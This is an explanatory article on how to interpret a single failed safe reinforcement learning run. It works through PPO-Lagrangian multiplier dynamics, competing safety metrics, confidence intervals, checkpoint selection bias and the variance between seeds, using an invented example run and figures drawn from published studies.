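# Interpreting small single-seed negative results when evaluating safe reinforcement learning methods

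## A safe reinforcement learning run and the three things it can be evidence about

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error while a second measurement, the cost, has to stay within a limit. The agent is a program that picks actions. Often it steers a simulated robot, and the cost counts unsafe events, such as hitting an obstacle. Researchers test a training method by running it and checking whether the trained agent keeps to the limit.

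Sometimes a researcher trains an agent once, evaluates every copy saved during training, and finds that every copy breaks the safety limit. The method may not work, but the failure could also come from a bug in the code, training that stopped too early, a bad setting, or bad luck in that particular run. Telling these explanations apart takes a fairly exact understanding of what happens inside a run and what the failure is evidence about.

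### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step, it receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment, usually a simulator, then returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, which in current systems is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. During training, the agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes those that led to more reward more probable and the rest less probable. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task. Ray, Achiam and Amodei note in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning suits problems where scoring behaviour is easier than working out good behaviour directly.

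An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to an end point, usually after a fixed number of steps. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards.

A designer who wants an agent to avoid hazards could subtract a penalty from its reward each time it hits one. Ray and colleagues explain that the designer must choose the size of the penalty before training, without being able to check which size gives the intended level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may produce an agent that learns nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the public announcement of the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and adjust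 the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

The constrained Markov decision process makes this idea exact. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define the process by its states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and a set of cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem for a policy π is:

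maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected return, C(π) is the expected cost, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. The policies that satisfy the inequality form the feasible set, and the solution is the policy in that set with the highest expected return.

Both quantities are averages over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still incur very high costs in some episodes. The definition above discounts costs, but experimenters commonly report the undiscounted sum over an episode, which can be much larger. For example, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.025 per step for 1,000 steps has an undiscounted episode cost of 25, but a discounted cost of about 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. From here on, the cost of an episode means the undiscounted sum.

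In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated environments, what counts as cost depends on the task. In the Goal task, a robot drives to a series of target positions and, depending on the version, incurs cost when it enters a hazard area, touches a pillar, or knocks a fragile vase. In the Velocity tasks, a walking robot gets more reward for moving faster but has to respect a constraint on its speed. The safety requirement conflicts with the task, and an agent that ignores cost can incur a lot of it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark that descends partly from Safety-Gymnasium, reports results for agents trained with and without attention to cost. On the easiest level of its own Goal task, the agent that ignored cost got a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4 per episode. The agent trained with a method called PPO-Lagrangian got 34.3 at a cost of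 24.9, just inside the limit of 25. On the Push task, where the robot has to move a block, reward fell much further, from 64.5 to 26.6, as cost fell from 227.7 to 17.6.

### How PPO-Lagrangian works

PPO-Lagrangian joins two older ideas. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and holds each new policy close to the one before it. The Lagrangian part comes from the mathematics of constrained optimisation and replaces a hard limit with a price. That price is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined problem in this form:

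minimise over λ ≥ 0, and maximise over π: R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

For any given λ, the term λ × d is a constant that no choice of policy can alter. So the policy's half of the problem reduces to maximising reward minus λ times cost. In the car example λ is the fine: it fixes how much reward one unit of cost cancels. In theory there is a best value of λ, at which solving the priced problem also solves the constrained one. Finding that value in advance can be about as hard as the learning problem itself, so PPO-Lagrangian looks for it during training. It repeats a short loop:

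1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the reward and the cost at every step.
2. Update the policy with PPO, using reward minus λ times cost as the thing to maximise.
3. Update λ by comparing the measured cost of those episodes with the limit.

The update in the last step is a single line:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

η is the multiplier's learning rate, a small positive number. λ rises while cost is above the limit, because the bracket is positive, and falls while cost is below it. The maximum with zero stops λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe events. Suppose λ is 0, η is 0.001, the measured cost is 58 and the limit is 25. The update adds 0.001 × 33, so λ becomes 0.033. One unit of cost now cancels about a thirtieth of a unit of reward, which will probably not change the agent's behaviour much, but the penalty builds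 up over repeated updates. As long as λ never touches zero after the start, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all the differences so far between cost and the limit. It therefore keeps rising until cost falls below the limit, even if cost is already falling. This lag is one reason cost can swing around the limit instead of settling on it.

The person running the method has to choose the starting value of λ and its learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page for a safe reinforcement learning software library, warns that results are sensitive to both. Large values can leave the agent with little reward, and small ones can leave it in violation of the limit. The same page also shows that a method's name does not fully determine its code, since its explanation updates the multiplier after the policy, while its outline of the program updates the multiplier first.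 Over a long run the difference is probably slight.

### Seeds, runs, checkpoints and evaluation episodes

During training, the program randomly draws the network's initial weights, samples each action from the policy's probabilities, and in many tasks also randomizes the layout of the environment (the Safety Gym tasks rearrange their obstacles at the start of every episode). A seed is the number that initializes the random generators used for these draws. A run is one complete training with one seed. A different seed gives another, independent run of the same program, and researchers often say "ten seeds" when they mean ten such runs.

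A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during a run. To judge a checkpoint, a researcher freezes its policy and runs it for a set of evaluation episodes, in which λ is not used. The safety metric is the rule for deciding from those episodes whether the checkpoint passes or fails. For instance, Tomilin and colleagues average the final policy's cost over 128 evaluation episodes and call the policy safe when the average is below 25.

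Checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The policy at update 60 is the policy at update 50 after ten more updates, so any bad luck at the start of the run affects both. Ten failing checkpoints from one run are therefore evidence of only one failed training run.

### The example run

The following run is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the later arguments concrete.

A researcher uses PPO-Lagrangian with one seed to train a simulated robot to reach goals while staying out of hazard areas. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. Training takes 2 million steps, divided into 100 updates of 20,000 steps, so each update uses 20 training episodes. The Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.001. The researcher saves a checkpoint every 10 updates and evaluates each of the ten checkpoints on 20 episodes. At every checkpoint, the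 standard deviation of cost between episodes is 20. The safety metric is whether the mean episode cost is at or below 25.

| Checkpoint | Training steps | Mean cost over 20 evaluation episodes | Approximate multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 58 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 55 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 600,000 | 49 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 46 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 41 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1,200,000 | 38 | 1.37 |
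| 7 | 1,400,000 | 36 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 1,600,000 | 33 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 1,800,000 | 34 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 31 | 1.71 |

The multiplier column is a calculation, not a measurement. It applies the update rule on the assumption that the training cost during each block of ten updates equalled the evaluation mean at the end of that block. Since cost was mostly falling, the true values would be a little higher. (A researcher with the training log would read them off directly.)

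All ten checkpoints exceed the cost limit, and the last comes closest, missing it by 6. Mean cost fell from 58 to 31 over the run, and it is hard to tell from the table whether it was still falling at the end. By then, one unit of cost cancels about 1.7 units of reward. Whether that penalty is large or small depends on how much reward the robot gains by cutting through a hazard, which the table doesn't show.

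Training for 2 million steps has brought the cost down to about the limit on at least one other task. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on a Velocity task with PPO-Lagrangian for the same 2 million steps under the same limit of 25, with ten seeds in each of two separate implementations. In both, reward ended up close to 3,000 and the episode cost hovered around 25. But that task had no hazards to steer around, and the multiplier settings differed from the example run's, so the comparison can't establish that 2 million steps should have been enough here.

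### Checkpoint, setup and method

Someone who says the example run failed could mean that the checkpoint, the training setup or the method failed. People easily confuse these claims because the same table of costs is evidence about all three. But it is much stronger evidence about some than others, and learning more about each requires a different kind of repetition.

The first thing the run can be evidence about is the checkpoint. Checkpoint 10 is one fixed policy with a true average cost, estimated at 31 from the 20 evaluation episodes. The claim that this policy breaks the limit is a claim about that average. More evaluation episodes can make the estimate as precise as needed, but more seeds won't help, since each new seed produces a different policy. Someone about to install this policy in a robot only needs to judge the checkpoint, whatever caused its behavior, because a policy made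 unsafe by a bug in the training code is still unsafe.

The training setup is the combination of code, settings and budget, and it produces a different policy for each seed. A claim about the setup is therefore a claim about its runs across many seeds, such as that most of them end above the limit or that their final costs average more than 25. Only more seeds can provide further evidence about such a claim. Evaluating checkpoint 10 on another 10,000 episodes would give a very precise figure for one policy but no information about the policies other seeds would produce. Spoor and colleagues, who used ten seeds for every configuration they tested, warn that a method with good average results can still produce individual runs that violate the limit, and that a method with poorer averages can occasionally produce one that satisfies it.

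A run can also be evidence about the method, PPO-Lagrangian itself, which is what most readers of a negative result want to hear about. The method leaves many choices open. Spoor and colleagues start the multiplier at 1 with a learning rate of 0.035, rescale the reward and cost parts of the policy update so that they balance when λ equals 1, and train for 35 million steps. In their main experiments, Tomilin and colleagues start it at 0 with a learning rate of 3, state the limit per step instead of per episode, and train for 500 million steps. (The two learning rates are not directly comparable, because they multiply different quantities.) Both groups are running PPO-Lagrangian, and so is the researcher in the example run. A hundred seeds of the example setup would give a very good idea of what happens at a learning rate of 0.001 and 2 million steps on one task, but not of what happens at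 0.01, on another task, or in another implementation. To learn about the method, a researcher has to vary the settings, the tasks and the implementations.

A method that does well in one setting may not do well in another, even when only the cost limit changes. Spoor and colleagues compared the multiplier update given above with a variant, borrowed from control engineering, that can respond to the current size of the violation as well as to its accumulated total. On the Button task, in which a robot presses a series of buttons, the plain update averaged a cost of 7.8 under a limit of 10, while the variant averaged 15.6 and exceeded the limit. Under a limit of 25 the order reversed, with the plain update averaging 26.7 and exceeding the limit, and the variant averaging 24.9 and narrowly meeting it. The margins at 25 are small compared with the spread between seeds, so the reversal shouldn't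 be treated as an established fact about this task. Still, even with ten seeds, testing at only one of the two limits would have produced a ranking that the other limit doesn't support. Spoor and colleagues recommend evaluating such methods at several cost limits on each task.

The implementation also affects the results. In the comparison on the four-legged robot, the reward stopped improving after roughly 1 million steps in one implementation and about 1.9 million in the other, and the slower one also exceeded the cost limit by more. The two programs differed in network size, optimiser defaults, how they kept actions within bounds, and how the simulator resolved contact with the ground. Tomilin and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these differences. If the comparison had stopped at 1.2 million steps, one implementation would have levelled off while the other was still improving,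 and a reader who saw only the method's name on both curves might have attributed the gap to chance.

A larger example from the field's history involves constrained policy optimisation, a rival method that recalculates its penalty at every update instead of carrying a multiplier forward. When Ray and colleagues tested it on the Safety Gym tasks, they were surprised to find that it did poorly beside the Lagrangian methods, and OpenAI described the finding as overturning a previous result. The new tasks may have been harder, or the code may have differed. Unfamiliarity with the method was probably not the reason, since Joshua Achiam, one of the three testers, was also first author of the 2017 paper that introduced it. Whatever the cause, the verdict on the two methods changed when researchers tested them on new tasks, which is a reason to treat any verdict from a single task as tentative.

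So the example run is decent evidence about checkpoint 10, weak evidence about the setup, and even weaker evidence about PPO-Lagrangian. If the setup fails over many seeds, there are four possible explanations. In an implementation failure, the code that ran is not the method as specified, or the evaluation does not measure what it is meant to. In a budget failure, the same code and settings would pass with longer training. In a tuning failure, the method fails at the settings tried but would pass at other practical settings, such as a higher learning rate for the multiplier. In a method failure, correct code with enough training and good settings still fails on a task where the limit can be met.

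These four explanations can overlap. In the example run, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped, and either more updates or a higher learning rate would have raised it further, so the run could have had both too small a budget and poor tuning. Only the last of the four counts against PPO-Lagrangian as a method; the other three are faults in how somebody built, trained or configured it. An unlucky seed is a different kind of explanation, because it would mean the setup usually passes and there is no general failure to explain.

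## What it means for a checkpoint to fail a safety metric

In the example run, checkpoint 10 failed because its mean cost over 20 episodes was 31, above the limit of 25. It might have passed under a different metric or on another 20 episodes, so it makes sense to check both possibilities before looking for a cause.

### Metrics that can disagree about the same agent

Researchers most often report mean episode cost, which can hide a few disastrous episodes. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a plane that has a 0.99 probability of landing safely, which may not be enough, and a car that stays in its lane only on average. They distinguish limits on the average cost, limits on the average cost of the worst cases, and limits that every episode must meet. For the strictest kind, their method adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's state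 and applies a large penalty once none is left.

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst cases. At the 10% level, it is the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) recommends this kind of measure for judging how risky a fixed policy is over repeated episodes, and treats that risk separately from variation between training runs. With 20 episodes, the worst tenth is only two episodes, so the estimate is rough.

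Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how long the violations last. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a metric that divides the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the largest value in each batch of training episodes and average over the batches. In their illustration, two paths have similar total cost, but one stays in the forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They argue that a long stay does more harm than a few brief crossings. That seems right for a motor that overheats, but not for a robot that can injure someone in a single step.

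A hypothetical example shows how far these metrics can diverge. Two agents each complete 20 episodes of 1,000 steps under a limit of 25. Agent A avoids every hazard in 18 episodes but gets stuck in one for 200 steps in each of the other two. Agent B touches 26 hazards in every episode, for one step each.

| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 26 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 10% | 100% |
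| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 200 | 26 |
| Longest unbroken violation | 200 steps | 1 step |

Agent A passes on mean cost and Agent B fails. If the designer had instead required an average cost of at most 50 over the worst tenth of episodes, Agent A would fail by a wide margin and Agent B would pass.

Something similar happens with real agents. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained several methods on a lane-keeping task in which the vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while following a path that swung out to 2.5 metres. Constrained policy optimisation kept 64.2% of episodes free of violations, and a Lagrangian method built on a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, managed only 30.0%. Yet the worst excursion beyond the boundary was 76.94 metres for constrained policy optimisation and 1.03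 metres for the Lagrangian method. A reader who cares about how often the vehicle leaves the lane would prefer the first, and one who cares about how far it goes would prefer the second. (The worst case in a set of episodes tends to grow with the size of the set, so it is only comparable between methods that had the same number of episodes, as these did.)

Some metrics describe the whole training run rather than one checkpoint. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds up the amount by which cost exceeded the limit at each update, counting updates below the limit as zero. For the example run, the total is about 1,710 if training costs matched the evaluation means. This equals the final multiplier divided by its learning rate, because the multiplier was adding up the same excesses. Ray and colleagues divide the total cost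 of training by the number of steps, which here gives about 0.042 per step, or some 84,000 units of cost over the whole run. These costs are harms that a safe final policy can't undo if a robot learns in the real world, but they may not matter at all if the policy is trained in simulation.

### The interval around one checkpoint's cost

The standard error of a checkpoint's measured mean cost, which is the typical size of its random error, is the standard deviation between episodes divided by the square root of the number of episodes. For checkpoint 10, that is 20/√20, or about 4.5. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repeated evaluations. With 20 episodes it extends about 2.09 standard errors on each side:

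31 ± 2.09 × 4.47 = 21.6 to 40.4

The interval contains 25, so the 20 episodes do not establish that checkpoint 10 fails. If its true mean cost were exactly 25, about one evaluation in ten would still give a mean of 31 or more. The intervals for checkpoints 8 and 9 also contain 25, starting at 23.6 and 24.6, while those for the first seven checkpoints lie entirely above it. The results therefore support the finding of failure for seven checkpoints rather than all ten. The other three are undecided, though each is more likely to fail than pass.

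If the mean stayed at 31 and the standard deviation did not change, running 200 episodes would reduce the standard error to 1.4 and narrow the interval to 28.2 to 33.8, which excludes 25. About 46 episodes would be just enough to exclude 25 under the same assumptions, but the mean might change with more episodes. The extra evaluation would take little compute, since 200 episodes require 200,000 simulator steps, a tenth of the number used in training, and involve no learning.

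This calculation assumes that the mean cost over the episodes is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable when costs don't vary too wildly. Agent A's costs vary too much for this. Their standard deviation is about 62, and the same formula gives an interval from −9 to 49, although cost can't be negative. Agent A could also have passed on mean cost by luck. If it got stuck in 15% of episodes in the long run, its true mean cost would be 30, but it would still have a 40% chance of getting stuck in at most two of 20 episodes. When a few episodes account for most of the cost, the researcher should count those episodes and estimate how often they occur.

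### Metrics that count rare events

Some events, such as a collision with a person, should almost never happen, and an evaluation may not contain any. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common such an event could still be: after n episodes without one, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. To derive it, find the rate p at which n clean episodes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

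(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is good above roughly 30 episodes.

Twenty clean episodes are therefore compatible with a collision in about one episode in seven. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 clean episodes. In the lane-keeping experiment, Yun and colleagues also trained agents with a heavy fixed penalty for leaving the safe region and no formal guarantee of safety. These agents had no violations in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 from each of ten separately trained policies. The upper limit on the violation rate is therefore 0.3% for any one policy and 0.03% for the average across all ten. Rates this low do occur. On a second task, in which a simulated drone flew a loop under a ceiling, agents trained with the same penalty went above the ceiling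 in about 0.1% of episodes.

A small evaluation can also fail an agent that meets the safety limit. Suppose the metric allows collisions in 1% of episodes, and an agent collides in one of 20, an observed rate of 5%. An agent that collides in exactly 1% of episodes would have at least one collision in 18% of such evaluations, so this result is weak evidence that the agent exceeds the limit. A single collision does refute a claim that the agent never collides.

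### Failure near a binding limit

When taking risks brings more reward, the best policy within the cost limit usually uses the whole allowance, and the limit is said to bind. The multiplier's update rule also pushes cost toward the limit, because a positive λ stops changing only when the measured cost equals the limit. Stooke and colleagues treat the limit as a setpoint, like the target temperature on a thermostat. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the update as driving cost toward the threshold.

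A Lagrangian method that works well therefore brings a policy's mean cost to the limit, which is also the threshold between passing and failing. Under a limit of 25, a policy with a true mean cost of 25 satisfies the constraint, but its measured mean over 20 episodes will be above 25 about half the time. With a standard error of 4.5, a policy with a true mean of 24 fails about 41% of evaluations, and one with a true mean of 26 passes about 41%. Results also vary between seeds. Spoor and colleagues report a mean cost of 9.06 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.46, under a limit of 10. On a normal approximation, about 35% of single runs would fail.

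Near the limit, a pass or fail label gives very little information, so it is better to report the size of the excess with its interval. Checkpoint 10 exceeds the limit by 6, with a 95% interval from 3.4 below the limit to 15.4 above it. Checkpoint 1 exceeds it by 33, with an interval from 23.6 to 42.4 above. A pass/fail table would mark both as fails, although only checkpoint 10 could be a policy that has settled at the limit.

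A designer who needs a clear pass can train to a stricter limit than the one used for judging, such as 20 instead of 25, though this sacrifices some reward. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that, for the two algorithms they analyse, a suitable margin can ensure that the final policy does not violate the constraint at all.

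### Why cost swings around the limit

The multiplier's lag also makes cost swing above and below the limit during training. Stooke and colleagues recognised the update rule as integral control, the engineering term for responding to an accumulated total of past errors. A simplified version of their analysis shows why this produces swings. Let e be the excess of cost over the limit, and let λ* be the value of the multiplier at which cost would hold steady. Then:

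rate of change of e = −b × (λ − λ*)

rate of change of λ = η × e

Here b measures how strongly the policy responds to the penalty. Combining the two lines gives an acceleration of e equal to −bη × e, the equation of a pendulum without friction. The multiplier λ lags cost by a quarter of a cycle. When cost falls to the limit, e is zero but λ is at its highest, so cost keeps falling. Cost reaches its lowest point when λ has dropped back to λ*, and λ keeps falling until cost has climbed back to the limit.

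Real training has some damping, so the swings often die down, but Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or a slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. On a task with a four-legged robot, raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but at the highest rates the agent earned less reward. On a similar task they examined more closely, the fast multiplier jumped between extremes, which appears to explain the lower reward.

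Their remedy was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update:

λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × I + K_D × max(0, cost − previous cost))

I is the running total of cost minus the limit, with a floor at zero, and the researcher chooses the three K values. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is essentially the ordinary multiplier update, with K_I as the learning rate. The K_P term responds to the present excess and vanishes when the excess does, which damps oscillation. The K_D term raises the penalty while cost is climbing, even below the limit, and has no effect while cost is falling.

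A proportional term can make the multiplier rise much faster. At the start of the example run, the excess of 33 moved the multiplier from 0 to 0.033. With K_I at 0.001 and K_P at 0.1, the first update would set it to about 3.3. Stooke and colleagues used those values on a simple Goal task with the same limit of 25, but they also rescaled the policy update, so the figures don't transfer directly. In their tests on the four-legged robot, averaged over four runs per setting, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of learning rates while reward stayed high.

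Six years later, Zhang and colleagues report that PID updates remain very sensitive to the K values and that good values rarely transfer between tasks. Their alternative keeps a running estimate of the disturbances that affect cost. It also replaces the fixed target with one that starts at the agent's current cost and declines smoothly to the limit. They report that this reduced the violation rate by up to 74%. Early checkpoints trained this way exceed the limit by design, so exceeding it at that stage is not evidence against the method.

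When cost oscillates around the limit, a checkpoint saved at a peak fails and one saved half a cycle later passes, so a few failing checkpoints may only reflect when they were saved. Timing can't explain the failures in the example run, because cost never fell to the limit and the multiplier never started to fall, so cost was still on its first descent when training stopped.

### The last policy and the average policy

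Methods like PPO-Lagrangian have convergence proofs, but many of these proofs don't apply to the policy that people deploy. Theorists call these methods primal-dual because they update a policy (the primal variable) and a multiplier (the dual variable) together. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual guarantee covers a mixture of all the policies visited during training. Using the mixture requires storing every policy and picking one at random each time. The mixture meets the limit on average over the random picks, up to a small error, but any single policy in it may violate the limit badly.

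An invented example with two routes shows why the guarantee takes this form. The fast route earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 50, and the slow route earns 10 at no cost. Under a cost limit of 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 15. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the two routes are equally good when λ is 0.2. If λ is slightly lower, always taking the fast route is best, and if it is slightly higher, always taking the slow one is. A policy that responds fully to λ therefore switches between costs of 50 and 0. Its cost can average 25 over time, but the last policy will be at one extreme or the other. Fixing λ at exactly 0.2 doesn't help, because every mix of the two routes is then equally good, not just the even split. Ding and colleagues warn against treating the constrained problem as an ordinary one with the right fixed penalty, a mistake known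 as the scalarization fallacy.

Work on last-iterate convergence looks for algorithms whose final policy has a guarantee of its own. A common approach is to reward the policy for keeping some randomness, which turns the abrupt switch between routes into a gradual change. Lu and colleagues do this, and they also make the multiplier leak a little at every update, as does one of the two algorithms that Ding and colleagues propose. In the notation used here, the leaking update is:

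new λ = max(0, (1 − ημ) × old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

μ is a small positive number that sets the size of the leak. The leak damps the swings, but it also moves the resting point. The multiplier now stands still when cost exceeds the limit by μ × λ, so the method settles slightly on the wrong side unless the designer shrinks μ or tightens the limit to compensate.

Lu and colleagues prove that the number of policy updates their main algorithm needs to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. They give the rate for the leaking algorithm of Ding and colleagues as 1/ε^6, so halving the error there takes 64 times as many. Both sets of proofs concern policies much simpler than neural networks, and neither covers PPO-Lagrangian as people run it.

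If a method's theoretical guarantee covers the mixture of saved policies, one policy above the limit does not contradict it. The appropriate test is to evaluate the mixture itself, by drawing a saved policy at random for each episode. But a robot that runs a single checkpoint incurs that checkpoint's safety cost, even if the average across the others is low.

The example run fails even when judged as a mixture of its policies. The average cost over all ten checkpoints is 42.1, which is higher than the last checkpoint's cost. Early policies make up less of the mixture as training continues, so a fairer test would use only the late checkpoints. The mean cost over checkpoints 8, 9 and 10 is 32.7, based on 60 episodes, with a 95% interval of about 27.5 to 37.8. A mixture of the last three policies therefore fails, although 20 episodes per checkpoint were too few to show that any one of them does.

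### Choosing the best checkpoint

If a researcher evaluates every checkpoint and reports the one with the lowest cost, the reported cost will tend to be too low, because the lowest measurement is usually partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true mean cost of 27 and therefore all fail. If each is evaluated over 20 episodes, with a standard error of 4.5, the lowest of the ten measured means will be about 20 on average, and there is a 98% chance that at least one checkpoint will appear to pass. With 100 such checkpoints, the lowest mean would be about 16 on average. Chan and colleagues note that unstable training requires more frequent checkpoints to catch the best performance, so the problem is likely to be worst for the least stable methods.

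The solution is to select a checkpoint on one set of episodes and evaluate it on another. Yun and colleagues selected a checkpoint for each seed using ten episodes, then evaluated it on 1,000 new ones. With the example run's standard deviation of 20, selecting on ten episodes between policies with true costs of 24 and 30 would still pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. But the 1,000 new episodes would give an unbiased estimate of the cost of whichever policy was selected.

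In the example run, checkpoint 10 is both the last checkpoint and the one with the lowest cost. If the researcher decided in advance to judge the last checkpoint, the estimate of 31 is unbiased. If the researcher picked it for its low cost, its true cost is probably somewhat higher. Selection cannot explain the failure in either case, because picking the best of ten checkpoints makes a pass more likely.

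## What a single seed can support

The interval of 21.6 to 40.4 around checkpoint 10's cost doesn't include the variation between seeds. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues compare a training run to a rat in a maze. To learn about a subspecies, a researcher has to average over many rats, because they differ in ways the researcher can't observe.

### Two sources of error

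A measured mean cost can miss the setup's long-run average for two reasons. The seed may have produced an unusually safe or unsafe policy, and the evaluation episodes may have been unusually easy or hard. The cost of episode j under the policy from seed i is:

cost = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all seeds and episodes, aᵢ is the distance of seed i's policy from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the distance of the episode from that policy's own mean. The average over n seeds with m episodes each contains n values of a and n × m values of e. If these are all independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, and averaging k of them divides the variance by k:

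variance of the measured mean = σ²(seed) / n + σ²(episode) / (n × m)

The square root of this is the standard error. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 between seeds and 20 between episodes.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Seed part | Episode part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 6.71 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 5.39 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.04 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3.00 |
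| 5 | 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.41 |

Increasing the number of episodes from 100 to 10,000 removes nearly all the episode error but lowers the standard error only from 5.39 to 5.00. Using five seeds with 20 episodes each keeps the total at 100 episodes, as in the second row, and lowers the standard error to 3.00, but it takes five times as much training.

If the spread between seeds were 5, the example run would give a 95% interval of about 17.9 to 44.1 for the setup's average cost. But the spread can't be estimated from one seed, because the usual formula for a standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is then zero. The researcher has to get the figure from somewhere else, and it varies widely between safe reinforcement learning tasks, as Tomilin and colleagues found when they ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks.

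*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) derives the same formula for reward in its appendix and estimates both parts for five simulated control tasks, using ten runs and ten episodes per run. For a walking two-legged robot, the standard deviation was about 283 between runs and 44 between episodes. For an arm reaching for a target, it was about 188 and 420, respectively. Going from 10 to 100 episodes per run would reduce the standard error by only about a sixth on the reaching task and would barely change it on the walking task.

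Researchers can also mistake episode noise for a difference between seeds. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then played 100 games with every trained agent. In one set of ten seeds, all the score distributions were similar, so a few games from each seed could have given the false impression that the seeds differed. With the numbers used here, 20-episode means would vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 even if there were no seed variance. Subtracting the episode part, σ²(episode) / m, from the variance of the measured means gives an estimate of the true variance between seeds.

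The formula assumes that each seed gets its own independent evaluation episodes. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a study of simulated driving, evaluated every run on one benchmark with the same 50 scenarios. Sharing scenarios makes runs easier to compare. But if those 50 happen to be hard, every run's cost goes up, and adding seeds won't average that out.

### Why ten checkpoints count as about one

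Averaging the example run's ten checkpoints adds very little information, because they all share one seed. When k results have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The second factor is called the design effect. Survey statisticians use it when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. Dividing k by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. For ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9, this is:

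10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10 / 9.1 ≈ 1.1

Saving more checkpoints can't raise the figure above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The correlation is across seeds and measures how strongly a seed that is worse than average at one checkpoint tends to be worse than average at another. The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and a researcher would need several runs to estimate the actual correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints are probably more alike than distant ones, so using one correlation for every pair is a simplification.

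The variance between seeds can't be estimated from one run's checkpoints either. With a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints, nine tenths of that variance comes from a shift that all ten checkpoints of a run share, and one tenth is separate for each checkpoint. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5, the shared shift has a standard deviation of 4.7 and the separate parts have one of 1.6. An unlucky shift of 5 raises every checkpoint in a run equally, so it doesn't change their scatter around the trend. A researcher who used that scatter to estimate the standard deviation between seeds would get 1.6 instead of 5, even with unlimited evaluation episodes.

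When they measure reliability, Chan and colleagues separate variation within a run from variation across runs. Within a run, they remove the trend and measure the remaining fluctuation. Across runs, they smooth out the short-term fluctuation before comparing the runs.

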